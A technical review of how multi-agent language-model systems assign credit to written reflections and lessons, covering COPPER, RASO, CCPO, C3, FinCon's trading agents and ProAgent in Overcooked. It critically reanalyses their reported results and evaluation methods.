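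The old score cancels out, so a reflection can earn credit even when the team does worse than before. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.5 but would have fallen to 0.3 without the booker's reflection, that reflection earns 0.2. Retroformer's rule would give it −0.1.

Leaving out one reflection at a time works well when only one matters, but less well when reflections overlap or depend on each other. The table shows four versions of the school trip. Ordering exactly the 3 coaches needed scores 1, and any other order scores 0.

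| Case | Score with neither | Counter's only | Booker's only | Both | Counterfactual rewards (counter, booker) | Shapley values (counter, booker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the counter's matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| The reflections clash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the first case, the counter learns to read the staff sheet, while the booker only promises to double-check. The failure returns when the counter's reflection is removed, but removing the booker's makes no difference.

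In the second, the counter learns to add up every sheet and the booker learns to ask whether the total includes staff. If the system removes either reflection, the other still leads to the right order, so both get zero reward. COPPER's supervised stage keeps only reflections with positive rewards, so it would discard both, even though they are useful.

For the third case, suppose that the counter reports pupils and staff as separate totals once it finds the second sheet, and that the booker adds them only if its own reflection includes that instruction. Removing either reflection causes a failure, so each gets full credit, and the rewards add up to 2 for a gain of 1. This does little harm in the supervised stage, which includes any reflection with a positive reward, but it inflates the values used to train the reward model.

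In the last and most troubling case, the counter's reflection is correct, but the booker's is the false rule from before, to order one coach more than the division gives. With both reflections, the agents count 102 people and order 4 coaches. Without the counter's, they count 94, work out that they need 2 coaches, add one, and arrive at the right answer of 3 by accident. The counter's correct reflection earns −1 because it fixes the miscount that would have offset the booker's extra coach.

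Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, handle some of these cases better. They average what a reflection adds over every order in which the reflections could arrive. If *v* is the score with a given set of reflections, the counter's share is

½ × [*v*(counter) − *v*(neither)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(booker)]

The shares always add up to the whole gain. Overlapping reflections split the credit instead of losing it. In the clash, each reflection gets 0, which at least doesn't penalize the correct one.

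Calculating Shapley values requires a score for every combination of reflections. Three agents need 8 runs, compared with 4 when leaving out one reflection at a time, and ten agents need 1,024, compared with 11. For two agents, however, COPPER already runs the team with both reflections and with each one alone, and the previous attempt can stand in for the run with neither if the actors behave consistently. Bo and colleagues could therefore have calculated Shapley values for their two-agent teams without extra runs.

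### What the reruns found

An appendix to the COPPER paper gives the number of reflections that raised or lowered the score in two sets from training. The untrained reflector wrote the first set, and the same model wrote the second after supervised training.

| Task | Reflector | Reflections | Raised the score | Lowered it | Made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA: questions over several articles | Untrained | 8,714 | 2,137 | 1,330 | 60% |
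| | Supervised | 8,822 | 1,679 | 1,985 | 58% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | Untrained | 3,147 | 398 | 417 | 74% |
| | Supervised | 3,204 | 384 | 409 | 75% |
| Checkmate in One Move: chess | Untrained | 17,466 | 682 | 461 | 93% |
| | Supervised | 17,892 | 412 | 444 | 95% |

Bo and colleagues also report 871 positive rewards in total for the untrained reflector on GSM8K, but their figures for the three agents add up to 398.

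Most reflections did not change the score. In mathematics and chess, three agents voted on the answer, so a reflection could change the score only if it changed the result of the vote. Most chess retries also failed regardless of what the agents had read.

Retroformer's rule produced no negative ratings in the mathematics and chess data, whereas the counterfactual reward from the reruns identified hundreds of reflections that apparently did harm.

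It is less clear how many of these rewards were accurate. If reflections had no effect and repeated attempts differed only by chance, removing a reflection would raise the score about as often as it lowered it. The supervised reflector's counts are close to this pattern, with slightly more negative rewards than positive ones on every task. Helpful and harmful reflections could also balance out, so the counts don't prove that the rewards were mostly noise. But each reward came from a single rerun, and the researchers did not repeat reruns to check the results.

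Supervised training also did not clearly help during data collection. With the untrained reflector's advice, 302 retries succeeded in chess and 284 in mathematics, but after supervised training these fell to 197 and 263. On HotPotQA, the number of improved attempts rose from 973 to 1,109. If both rounds used the same problems, this first stage of training made the reflector less useful on two of the three tasks. The reflector ran at a high temperature during data collection and at zero in the final tests, which might explain why the test results were more favourable.

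### How the researchers tested it

The actors were GPT-3.5 models, and the reflector was LongChat-7B, a small open model that accepts long inputs. Bo and colleagues collected training data from 2,000 HotPotQA tasks, 2,000 chess tasks and 3,000 GSM8K tasks, then tested on 100 problems from each set.

Each team had up to five trials at a problem. After each trial, the system was told whether the answer was correct, and if it was wrong, the reflector's prompt included the fact that the team had failed. The final success rate is therefore the share of problems that a team solved within five trials with this feedback.

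Some retries may also have succeeded without better reasoning. On HotPotQA, the reflector had instructions to suggest a different wording in case the team's answer had already been right, such as a more concise answer or one that reused words from the question. Since the test accepted only exact matches, rewording a correct answer could turn a failure into a success.

The agents in these tests cooperated in two ways. On HotPotQA, a student agent searched for information and answered the question, while a teacher agent commented on each step and told it to continue or rethink. Both were GPT-3.5, so the teacher had no superior knowledge. In mathematics and chess, three agents proposed answers, read one another's and revised their own. Bo and colleagues call this a debate, although the agents shared the goal of a correct team answer and none had an opposing side to defend.

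### Results

Bo and colleagues report gains of 31.8%, 18.5% and 86.4% relative to the first attempt. The chess gain looks far larger than the others because so few chess problems were solved on that attempt. Each test had 100 problems, so the percentages correspond to the following numbers of problems, which also fit the ranges on the paper's graphs.

| Task | First attempt, GPT-3.5 actors | After five trials | First attempt, GPT-4 actors | After five trials |
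|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 44 | 58 | 47 | 60 |
| GSM8K | 81 | 96 | 89 | 97 |
| Checkmate in One Move | 22 | 41 | 30 | 46 |

Much of the improvement did not require a trained reflector. On HotPotQA, untrained LongChat raised the first-attempt score by 15.9%, to about 51 problems, and untrained GPT-3.5 raised it by 22.7%, to about 54. With trained LongChat, the score was about 7 problems higher than with the untrained version and 4 higher than with GPT-3.5. The researchers gave no error bars, citing the cost of running the models.

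The results with GPT-4 actors are more useful to developers. Bo and colleagues applied the reflector they had trained with GPT-3.5 teams to GPT-4 teams, without further training. After five trials, it did about as well as GPT-4 writing its own reflections. A small model can apparently learn to give advice that a stronger actor can use, without being retrained for each new actor.

COPPER's reflections were better targeted than GPT-3.5's, though not always accurate. One HotPotQA question asked for the birth year of the actress who starred in the 1935 film *In Person*. The student's last search named Ginger Rogers, but the teacher misread the result as Janet Gaynor and told the student to continue. The student then ran out of searches and gave the wrong year. GPT-3.5's reflection for the teacher was mostly about the student's poor searches, while COPPER's at least included advice to suggest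 a specific search. Neither model's reflections covered the teacher's confusion of the two actresses.

### Which parts mattered

Removing either the counterfactual reward or PPO lowered the final success rate on all three tasks. Without the counterfactual reward, every agent's reflection received the team's change in score as its reward. The counterfactual reward also helped when the researchers used it only to choose examples for supervised training, which suggests it picks out better reflections despite its noise.

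PPO's contribution is harder to explain. On HotPotQA and GSM8K, the reflector with supervised training alone was ahead for the first two rounds, and full COPPER overtook it later. Bo and colleagues suggest that PPO taught the reflector to give up early success for a larger benefit later. But the counterfactual reward covers only the next attempt, so nothing in the training favours a delayed benefit. With 100 problems and one run, the change in lead could also be due to chance.

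The shared reflector did better than a separate one for each agent. It had more training data, and the comparison also favoured it slightly because the researchers used the same training settings for all the separate reflectors instead of tuning each one. Leaving the role descriptions out of the prompt made COPPER slightly worse. When the researchers withheld information about the other agents, COPPER still beat the untrained reflectors, but its chess success rate ended at about 27% at most, compared with 41% in the main test.

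Replacing LongChat with Llama-3-8B gave a 17.3% gain on GSM8K, or about 95 problems, so the method does not depend on a particular reflector model.

### Counterfactual credit since COPPER

*RASO* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps COPPER's shared reflector but drops the step of rerunning the task with one agent's reflection removed. Its agents set discounts and advertising budgets for products on an online marketplace. One agent diagnoses the product's situation, another supplies specialist information, and a third writes explicit if-then rules before proposing an action. The reflector criticises the proposal before it takes effect, so the team can revise it without first losing money.

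RASO rates a reflection by how much the revised action raises both forecast sales and a language model's rating of the team's reasoning. It treats the agent that the language model rates lowest as the source of the problem and trains the reflector to criticise that agent. Niu and colleagues call this a counterfactual reward, but it credits each agent according to the language model's opinion rather than a test of what the team would have done without that agent's reflection.

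The sales score was 0.85 without reflection, 0.98 with Reflexion and 1.16 with RASO. An untrained version of RASO already reached 1.11, so most of its lead over Reflexion came from the rules and the rest of the design. Training and evaluation also used the same kinds of score, which favours the trained version. A one-week test on the live marketplace is stronger evidence. RASO raised the share of products that met their target from 10.82% to 11.52% and the value of sales by 1.34% compared with agents that reasoned step by step without reflection, but the test did not include Reflexion or COPPER.

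*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the leave-one-out idea to the agents themselves. In its method, CCPO, a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's reward starts from the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. The Thinker gets nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway, and loses a point if bad reasoning turns the Solver's right answer into a wrong one. CCPO uses no written reflection, and training changes the weights of both agents.

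The Solver can't have a reward of this kind, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. CCPO instead rewards it with a mix of the pair's score and its solo score, giving the pair's score more weight when the Thinker has recently been helpful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a full Shapley calculation and can be misleading when the agents' contributions interact strongly.

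The table compares CCPO with giving both agents the same reward. It shows accuracy on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The training algorithm was GRPO.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
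| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons across five test sets. With GSPO, a related training algorithm, it won four comparisons, lost three and tied three. Each result comes from one training run, and CCPO used more computation, so the evidence for a general advantage is weak. Li and colleagues similarly say that crediting each role can help but does not always do better.

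*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a sharper criticism of leave-one-out methods. Deleting an agent's message gives the next agent an input it would rarely see in normal use. The resulting score measures the value of having any message from that agent rather than none, but a developer wants to know whether this message was better than the others the agent could have written. More reruns do not remove the error. The error is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't change which one looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

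COPPER has a milder version of this problem, because an actor without a new reflection still has an ordinary prompt, much like the one for its previous attempt. But COPPER rewards a reflection by comparing it with no reflection, so a vague reminder that happens to make the actor look again can earn as much as a precise diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, C3, which replaces a message instead of deleting it. Suppose an agent writes two plans, and the rest of the team completes the task four times from each. If the first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one, their average scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Each plan's credit is its own average minus the other's, so the first gets 0.5 and the second −0.5.

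To test the rewards directly, the researchers compared C3's ranking of messages with a ranking based on 16 fresh reruns of each message. Using four reruns per message, C3 reached a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement. This was close to the practical limit, because two separate 16-rerun rankings correlated at only 0.73. A model trained to predict each message's value reached 0.29. That low score is a reason for concern about COPPER, which relies on a learned reward model during PPO, although the researchers did not test COPPER's reward model.

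Training with C3 also produced better teams. On MATH500, a pair of Qwen3-4B agents reached 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit. These are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than CCPO's results. However, the agents could write at most 512 tokens per answer. With a limit of 2,048, C3's average gain over the untrained model on four test sets was 2.26 points, compared with 1.17 for a method that used a learned value predictor. Part of the larger advantage at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to keep answers within the limit.

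The rewards became unreliable in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for the first agent's messages in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages the same way. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of message had almost no effect on the final answer, so there was little difference for the reruns to measure. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, identifies the computation required as another limit, since longer runs with more messages need more and longer reruns.

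Reruns also require returning the system to its state before the message. Restoring the text is enough if the agents communicate only through text. But if an agent has queried a changing website or sold shares, the system must record and restore everything that affects what happens next, or redraw any random part. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for systems that can do neither, which rules out exact reruns of live trading.

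## Passing written lessons through a hierarchy: FinCon

FinCon, which Yu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, trains on past market data, so it can replay the same months as often as needed. A risk-control component compares two complete runs, writes down why one earned more than the other, and adds the explanation to the agents' prompts. Unlike COPPER, FinCon doesn't remove one agent's lesson to see what changes.

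### Analysts, manager and risk control

FinCon copies the organisation of an investment firm. Its seven types of analyst agent each process one kind of source. Some read news or company filings, one works from recordings of earnings calls (in which executives discuss results with investors), and others calculate statistics from prices. They send short summaries to a manager, the only agent that decides on trades. The analysts don't discuss the market with one another. Yu and colleagues expect this to reduce communication overhead, but they did not test a version in which the analysts talk to one another.

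When FinCon trades a single stock, the manager chooses each day to buy, sell or hold. "Sell" means selling short, which is borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, so FinCon can profit if the price falls. For a portfolio, the manager chooses a direction for each stock, and a conventional optimisation program sets the amounts by weighing expected return against risk.

For each decision, every agent retrieves the five highest-ranked items from its memory. The ranking depends on relevance and recency, and items lose importance with age at a rate that depends on their source, since an annual report stays useful longer than a news story. The manager also tells the analysts which information contributed to gains and losses, and an item it considers critical to a gain receives 5 extra points of importance. This is a simple form of credit assignment, but it relies on the manager's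 opinion, so a news story the manager cites can gain importance even if the share price rose for unrelated reasons.

### Feedback during a run

The risk-control component monitors conditional value at risk (CVaR), which in FinCon is the average of the worst 1% of daily profits and losses. In a record of the latest 200 trading days, the worst 1% is two days. If those days brought losses of $5,000 and $3,000, CVaR is −$4,000. A new loss of $6,000 would replace the $3,000 loss among the worst two and lower CVaR to −$5,500.

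A fall in CVaR triggers an alert, and the manager trades cautiously that day and writes a reflection on its recent decisions. Any day that ends in a loss also triggers a reflection, even if CVaR stays the same, as it would after a $1,000 loss in this example. Both triggers are active in training and in the final test.

The alarm responds to losses that have already happened, and to very few of them. FinCon's main test covered about 171 trading days, so the worst 1% of its results is only one or two days. A reckless trade that makes money also sets off neither trigger, so the manager has no prompt to examine it until the run is over.

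### Feedback between runs

The second feedback path, conceptual verbal reinforcement, works only during training, where each run, or episode, is one pass through the same months.

1. The team trades through the training period, and the system records its decisions and daily profits and losses.
2. After another run, the system checks which of the latest two earned more.
3. The risk-control component reads the trades behind sustained gains and losses in both runs. It summarises each run's approach under headings such as price momentum (the recent trend in the price), news and quarterly reports.
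4. It compares the summaries and explains why one run did better.
5. The system calculates the percentage of trading decisions that were the same in both runs.
6. Using the explanation and this percentage, the risk-control component rewrites the prompts. The manager receives the new investment beliefs first, and only the analysts they concern receive them afterwards.

The lessons are "conceptual" because they are about kinds of information and how to use them. A lesson such as "give more weight to momentum than to the quarterly report" can apply to new dates, unlike "sell Google on 3 February".

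The beliefs for Alphabet (GOOG) became more specific with training. The first update recommended systematic rules for using momentum but did not supply any. By the last update, after four runs, the advice was to sell when momentum was negative and buy when it was positive. Other parts remained poor instructions for a trading agent. One recommendation was to "further develop a systematic approach to quantify the impact of news", which is a job for the system's developers. The advice on quarterly reports was to put immediate market signals ahead of strong results, and then to balance the two more evenly.

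### The gradient analogy

Yu and colleagues describe the rewriting step as textual gradient descent. In ordinary gradient descent, a program calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

If raising a weight by 1 would raise the error by about 3, the gradient for that weight is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program lowers the weight by 0.3.

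FinCon's version is

new prompts = M(old prompts, overlap, explanation)

where M is the risk-control component. The explanation stands in for the gradient, because it suggests what to change. The overlap, which is the percentage from step 5, stands in for the learning rate. If one run's decisions over five days are buy, buy, hold, sell, sell and the next run's are buy, hold, hold, sell, buy, three of the five match and the overlap is 60%. An earlier prompt optimiser had used the amount of editing to the prompt as its learning rate. Yu and colleagues measure the change in behaviour instead, which is sensible because a small edit can change many trades and a long one may change none.

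But a developer sets a learning rate to control the size of the next step, whereas overlap measures how much behaviour changed after the last one, and the formula doesn't use it to scale the next edit. Overlap is closer to a check on whether training has settled. For GOOG it rose from 46.9% to 71.4% and then 81.6%, so the trades were becoming more consistent, though not necessarily better. These percentages equal 23, 35 and 40 out of 49, so they apparently cover 49 decisions or a multiple of 49, not all of the roughly 190 trading days in the training period.

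Some of the difference between runs is also random. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a test of language models as designers of trading strategies, found very different trades across runs even with settings meant to make the output repeatable. An overlap of 80% may therefore be the most FinCon can reach even when its prompts don't change. Running the same prompts twice would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

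The direction of the update is also uncertain. A small enough step along a true gradient reduces the error, but FinCon's explanation, like any reflection, is a model's guess, and the more profitable run may have been luckier. FinCon's training, unlike GEPA's, has no step that discards a new prompt if it scores worse.

Other work has found similar problems with the analogy. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) points out that a textual gradient describes how to change a prompt but not where, so its method has a model mark the words to edit before rewriting them. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how they behave. FinCon's updates may therefore help even though they lack the properties that make gradient descent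 dependable.

### The trading results

All the language-model agents in the experiment used GPT-4-Turbo. FinCon trained on data from 3 January to 4 October 2022, and Yu and colleagues tested it from 5 October 2022 to 10 June 2023 on eight stocks and two portfolios of three stocks each. They compared it with holding the stock throughout ("buy-and-hold"), with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and with four other language-model agents. The table leaves out the reinforcement-learning agents, which earned less than FinCon on every stock where they produced results. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, so a higher ratio means more return for the risk taken.

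| Stock | FinCon: return (Sharpe) | Buy-and-hold: return (Sharpe) | Best other language-model agent: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 82.9% (1.97) | 6.4% (0.15) | 34.6% |
| Amazon | 24.8% (0.90) | 2.0% (0.07) | −5.6% |
| NIO | 17.5% (0.34) | −77.2% (−1.45) | 0.9% |
| Microsoft | 31.6% (1.54) | 27.9% (1.23) | 21.5% |
| Apple | 27.4% (1.60) | 22.3% (1.11) | 20.8% |
| GOOG | 25.1% (1.05) | 22.4% (0.89) | 0.3% |
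| Netflix | 69.2% (2.37) | 57.3% (1.79) | 61.3% |
| Coinbase | 57.0% (0.83) | −21.8% (−0.31) | 19.3% |

FinCon had the highest return on each of the eight stocks. Its lead over buy-and-hold was large on Tesla, Amazon, NIO and Coinbase, where holding earned little or lost money. On Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet, the lead was 5 percentage points or less.

Yu and colleagues calculate returns by adding up daily logarithmic returns, which understate large gains and overstate large losses. Netflix's 57.3% corresponds to an ordinary gain of 77.4%, and NIO's −77.2% to an ordinary loss of 53.8%. For short positions the formula reverses the sign, so someone who sold NIO short on the first day and bought it back on the last would show a 77.2% gain, although the actual profit was 53.8% of the shares' starting price. This favours FinCon over buy-and-hold on falling stocks, but not over the other agents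 that could sell short.

On the first portfolio (Tesla, Microsoft and Pfizer), FinCon returned 113.8% with a Sharpe ratio of 3.27. The next best method, a reinforcement-learning agent, returned 19.5%. On the second (Amazon, General Motors and Eli Lilly), FinCon returned 32.9%, compared with 15.1% for equal holdings of all three stocks.

The paper's claim that FinCon leads on every measure is false for the second portfolio. FinCon's maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low, was 21.5%, compared with 14.7% for equal holdings and 15.8% for the reinforcement-learning agent. Yu and colleagues make the same claim about an extra test on Tesla in the volatile months from April to October 2022, but FinCon's drawdown there was 45.2%, compared with 8.5% for one reinforcement-learning agent. FinCon was the only agent to make money in that test, with a return of 22.5%. It lost 8.4%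 on the first portfolio in the same months, which was less than the other methods lost.

### What the belief updates contributed

Yu and colleagues retested FinCon without its belief updates to find out whether the written lessons mattered. In a separate experiment, they removed the CVaR alarm.

| Asset | Full FinCon: return (Sharpe) | Without belief updates | Without the CVaR alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
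| GOOG | 25.1% (1.05) | −11.9% (−0.50) | −1.5% (−0.01) |
| NIO | 17.5% (0.34) | 8.2% (0.16) | −52.9% (−1.00) |
| First portfolio | 113.8% (3.27) | 28.4% (1.18) | 14.7% (1.14) |

FinCon did worse without the belief updates in all three cases. This comparison is the most direct evidence that its verbal feedback helps, because both versions used the same model and traded over the same dates. Yu and colleagues conclude that the beliefs matter more than the alarm, but the returns they report support this only for GOOG. On NIO and the portfolio, removing the alarm reduced returns more than removing the belief updates did.

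The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. On the portfolio, removing the beliefs lowered the return by 85 percentage points and removing the alarm lowered it by 99, which together exceed the full system's return of 114%. The two parts may depend on each other, or results may vary widely from run to run, and the paper gives no range for them. Running a version with neither part several times would help to separate these explanations.

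The experiment also does not show that the risk-control component correctly identified why one run beat another. The final advice for GOOG includes the familiar trading rule of buying in a rising market and selling in a falling one. A fixed prompt with the same rule might have done as well without any comparison of runs.

### Chance, selection and trading costs

Eight months is a short time to judge a trading strategy. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly √(252 ÷ number of trading days in the test), since a year has about 252 trading days. For 171 days this is about 1.2, so a Sharpe ratio has to be above roughly 2.4 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. None of FinCon's eight single-stock results reaches this level, and only the first portfolio does. Differences between strategies that trade the same stock can be measured more precisely, because both face the same price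 movements, and Yu and colleagues report that FinCon's lead over the next best model was statistically significant.

However, their significance test can't correct for how they chose the results. In the main text, each result is described as the median of five runs, but according to an appendix, the reported results come from the setting with the highest return in the test period. Both can be true if the researchers chose a setting, then took the median of its five runs. But they would still have used the test data to choose the setting, which makes the results look better than a new user should expect.

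The assets were not a random sample either. FinCon's stock-selection agent picked the portfolios from 42 stocks that each had more than 800 news articles. A system that depends on news might do much worse with companies that get less news coverage.

The appendix's formula for returns also leaves out trading costs, including commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the fee for borrowing shares. It only multiplies each day's price change by 1, 0 or −1, according to the manager's decision. If trading costs came to 0.1% of the value traded, each switch from a bought position to a short one would cost 0.2% of the position's value, because it requires selling twice that value. Twenty switches would cost 4%, enough to remove FinCon's lead over buy-and-hold on Microsoft and GOOG, though not on Tesla.

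### Knowledge of the test period

A backtest, or test on past data, should give the trader only information from before each decision. A language model can break this condition even when the test data has no mistakes, because its training text may describe what happened next. For example, FinCon's manager might buy Tesla in January 2023 because its model's training text covered the recovery that followed. Researchers call this look-ahead bias or leakage.

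Yu and colleagues don't say which version of GPT-4-Turbo they used. OpenAI released the first version in November 2023 with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2023, and later versions had a cutoff of December 2023. The model could therefore have known about most or all of the test period. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which proposes stricter tests for financial agents, cites evidence that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the stated one. An earlier cutoff might exclude the end of FinCon's test period from the model's training data, but probably not the beginning.

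Leakage alone doesn't guarantee a profit, since the other four language-model agents also used GPT-4-Turbo and all lost money on Amazon. Leakage could still have helped FinCon more than the others if FinCon's prompts drew out more of what the model had learned about those months. For the same reason, the experiment without belief updates reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Later tests of trading agents

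Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, introduced FINSABER, a framework for testing trading agents over the period from 2004 to 2024. It charges commissions and includes companies that later left the stock market, since a test on today's successful companies would favour any strategy that buys shares.

FinCon's code was not public, so FINSABER instead tested two systems that FinCon had beaten, FinMem and FinAgent. On randomly chosen stocks, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Neither agent showed statistically significant skill after accounting for its exposure to the market. Both took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. FINSABER did not remove leakage, but leaked knowledge should have helped the language models, so it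 can't explain their poor results.

FinCon doesn't necessarily share these failures. Li and colleagues recommend risk controls that respond to market conditions, and FinCon's CVaR alarm is meant to be such a control. FinMem and FinAgent also did poorly on several stocks in the FinCon paper, so the two studies agree about them. But FINSABER casts doubt on the kind of evidence behind FinCon, which is a win on a few well-known stocks over a few months.

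FINSABER tested FinCon's method of choosing stocks, a statistical formula that favours a high Sharpe ratio and low correlation with other stocks. Buying and holding its choices gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.39, slightly above the 0.32 for random choices and well below the 0.70 for picking the least volatile stocks. This result isn't evidence about FinCon's verbal feedback, because the formula doesn't use any.

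Li and colleagues also compared FinCon's published results with simple trading rules over the same eight months. On NIO, four rules did better than FinCon, with returns of 22% to 31% and Sharpe ratios of 0.68 to 0.94. One of them held the stock only around the end of each month. Some rules also had higher Sharpe ratios on Microsoft and Apple, while FinCon had the highest on the other five stocks. The returns are not exactly comparable, since FINSABER compounds them in the ordinary way, and when several rules are tested, one may do better by luck. But Yu and colleagues did not include such rules in their single-stock comparison, and a rule that needs almost no computation is a natural minimum for a team of language models to beat.

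*Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that popular trading agents did much worse on data from after the release of their underlying models, with even the best dropping by 50%, and attributes the decline to leaked information. But market conditions also change between periods, so the decline alone does not prove that leakage caused it. According to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), most agents also failed to beat buy-and-hold in StockBench, a test on large US companies from March to July 2025. The review adds that search tools can also leak future information if a database misdates a document. FinCon retrieves dated items from memory, so its results depend on those dates being right.

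Hiding the identity of the stocks makes it possible to test a model on older data. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) does this for large Chinese companies by masking details that could reveal the stock or the period, and checks the masking with ten attempts to undo it. It also separates returns due to choosing particular stocks from returns due to the whole market or a general investment style. Both methods would suit FinCon, whose first portfolio may have gained from a few large bets on the market's direction. But some of FinCon's sources would be hard to disguise, since a news story or an earnings call usually identifies the company.

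Trading in real time avoids leakage without masking, but nobody can repeat the same weeks with different prompts. A single live run is also statistically unreliable, according to *AlphaForgeBench*, because the same agent can trade very differently in another run. A live test of FinCon's belief updates would therefore need several copies with the updates and several without, all trading over the same dates.

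## Correcting plans while working with an unfamiliar partner: ProAgent

ProAgent corrects its plans during a game, while working in a kitchen with a partner it has never met, whereas FinCon rewrites its beliefs after a complete run through months of trading. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed ProAgent for tasks in which the players don't talk to each other, so each has to work out what the other is doing by watching.

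### Overcooked-AI and zero-shot coordination

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two chefs try to serve as many soups as they can before time runs out. A chef puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook, collects it in a dish and serves it, according to the instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025), another study that used the game. The chefs can duplicate each other's work, and they can get in each other's way because they can't stand on the same square. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, which makes this a common-interest task.

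The kitchen's layout determines how much the chefs need each other. In Counter Circuit, a narrow corridor runs around a central counter, and either chef could make a soup alone. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the chefs. One can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots and the serving point, so neither can make a soup alone.

Zero-shot coordination means playing with a partner never met in training. It is hard for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because they often pick up habits that work only with their training partners. For example, two agents that always train together might both learn to walk clockwise around a corridor. If one then meets a partner who walks the other way, they may block each other until time runs out. The usual remedy is to train with many different partners, which takes a lot of computation and works only if those partners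 resemble the ones the agent meets later. ProAgent has no training stage. Instead, a language model reads the rules and a few worked examples, and reasons about whichever partner it gets.

### One decision, step by step

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the process with two chefs, Alice and Bob, where ProAgent controls Alice.

1. A program describes the state of the game in words. Alice and Bob have empty hands, and the pot is empty.
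2. The language model analyses the scene and predicts what Bob intends to do. It expects him to fetch a dish.
3. With that prediction in mind, it chooses a skill for Alice from a fixed list. It decides that she should pick up an onion.
4. A component called the Verificator checks the skill's preconditions, which are the things that must be true before Alice can carry it out.
5. A path-finding program turns the skill into individual moves and finds another route if Bob is in the way.
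6. Bob picks up an onion instead of a dish. The system records what he did, and the model can take this into account when it next plans.

Suppose the model had told Alice to fill a dish with soup. The check in step 4 would fail because she has no dish and there is no soup. The system would then prompt the model to explain the failure, and the model would go through the preconditions and list the unmet ones. With this explanation in its prompt, it would choose a new skill. Zhang and colleagues designed three rounds of questions for such failures but found that one was usually enough.

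ProAgent describes two ways to do step 6, belief correction. The system can replace the prediction with what Bob did, which leaves the model with an accurate record, or it can keep the prediction and mark it as wrong, so that the model can reason about its mistake. The second option is more useful if the mistakes have a pattern, for example if Bob always fetches onions before dishes.

### Why this text is not a reward

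The explanation of a failed skill shows the model what to fix. Alice loses no points for it, and the system doesn't train the model to receive fewer such messages. The same is true of the correction about Bob. Bob never reads any of this text, so it can't encourage or reprimand him.

Both corrections rely on information from outside the model. The rules of the game determine whether a skill is possible, and Bob's behaviour shows whether the prediction was right. But neither correction shows whether a plan was good. For example, if Alice and Bob each carry an onion to a pot that needs only one more, both plans pass the precondition check even though one trip is wasted.

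The corrections are also short-lived. In the main tests, ProAgent's model received only the most recent record of play, whereas Reflexion writes a lesson after a whole attempt and keeps it for the next one.

### Tests with trained partners

Zhang and colleagues compared ProAgent with five trained methods. In self-play (SP), an agent trains with copies of itself. In population-based training (PBT), it trains within a changing group of agents. The later methods FCP, MEP and COLE are meant to prepare an agent for a wider range of partners. Each method played with every other on five layouts and in both positions, with five episodes (complete games) per pair. The table gives average scores from two layouts.

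| Layout and position | SP | PBT | FCP | MEP | COLE | ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit, Player 0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 95.5 | 126.3 |
| Counter Circuit, Player 1 | 60.7 | 54.3 | 60.0 | 81.5 | 100.8 | 128.5 |
| Forced Coordination, Player 0 | 6.7 | 15.3 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 49.7 |
| Forced Coordination, Player 1 | 30.2 | 61.7 | 32.2 | 39.3 | 57.3 | 31.0 |

As Player 0, ProAgent had the highest average score on all five layouts. As Player 1, it came first on three, scored slightly below FCP in Cramped Room (194.2 against 196.0) and did badly in Forced Coordination, with 31.0 against 61.7 for PBT. Zhang and colleagues mention only the loss to PBT, but FCP, MEP and COLE also scored higher in Forced Coordination, so ProAgent came fifth out of six. The standard errors on this layout were large (33.9 for ProAgent and 46 for PBT), so the exact order is uncertain.

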